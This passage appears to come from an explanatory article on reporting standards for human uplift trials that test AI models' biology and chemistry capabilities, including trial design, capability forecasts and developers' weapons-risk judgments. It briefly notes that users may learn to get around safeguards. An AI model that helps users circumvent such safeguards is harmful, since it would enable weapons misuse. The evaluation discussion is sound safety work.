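The main STREAM standard covers benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues add provisional advice for human uplift studies. Developers should disclose what training in using AI participants had received, how experienced they already were, which models they used, and whether safeguards or extra tools were in place. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a null result comes from a weak model or unskilled users. Adding weekly figures for use and success could show whether participants were still improving when the trial ended.

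The standard also asks developers to predict how a model's performance might improve in the three to six months after release as people find better techniques and tools for using it. If the weights will be public, the prediction should also cover the next 12 to 24 months. Developers have to explain the prediction to get full credit, and that explanation would be a natural place to state what they assume about users' skill.

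Trials for release decisions often use written tasks, which take less time than laboratory work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two biology uplift trials, one of them on virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 may have had a higher average than Opus 4.5 because it is a worse model, but chance or differences between participants could also explain the gap, so a report needs to describe the users of each model.

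Written tasks can also give very different results from laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done on a computer. This is compatible with Active Site's null result, because novices who know what to do may still lack the practical skill to do it.

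Developers no longer wait for a laboratory trial to show that novices can succeed before treating a model as high-risk. In August 2026, OpenAI treated its updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its risk framework. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It judges the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

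For known weapons, then, these developers already assume a dangerous level of capability, and growth in novices' skill mainly affects how strong the safeguards need to be. Users may also learn to get around the safeguards, but a trial run with the safeguards off can't measure this. For novel weapons, the uncertainty is about expert teams, and trials with novices offer little guidance on how fast such teams would learn. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.
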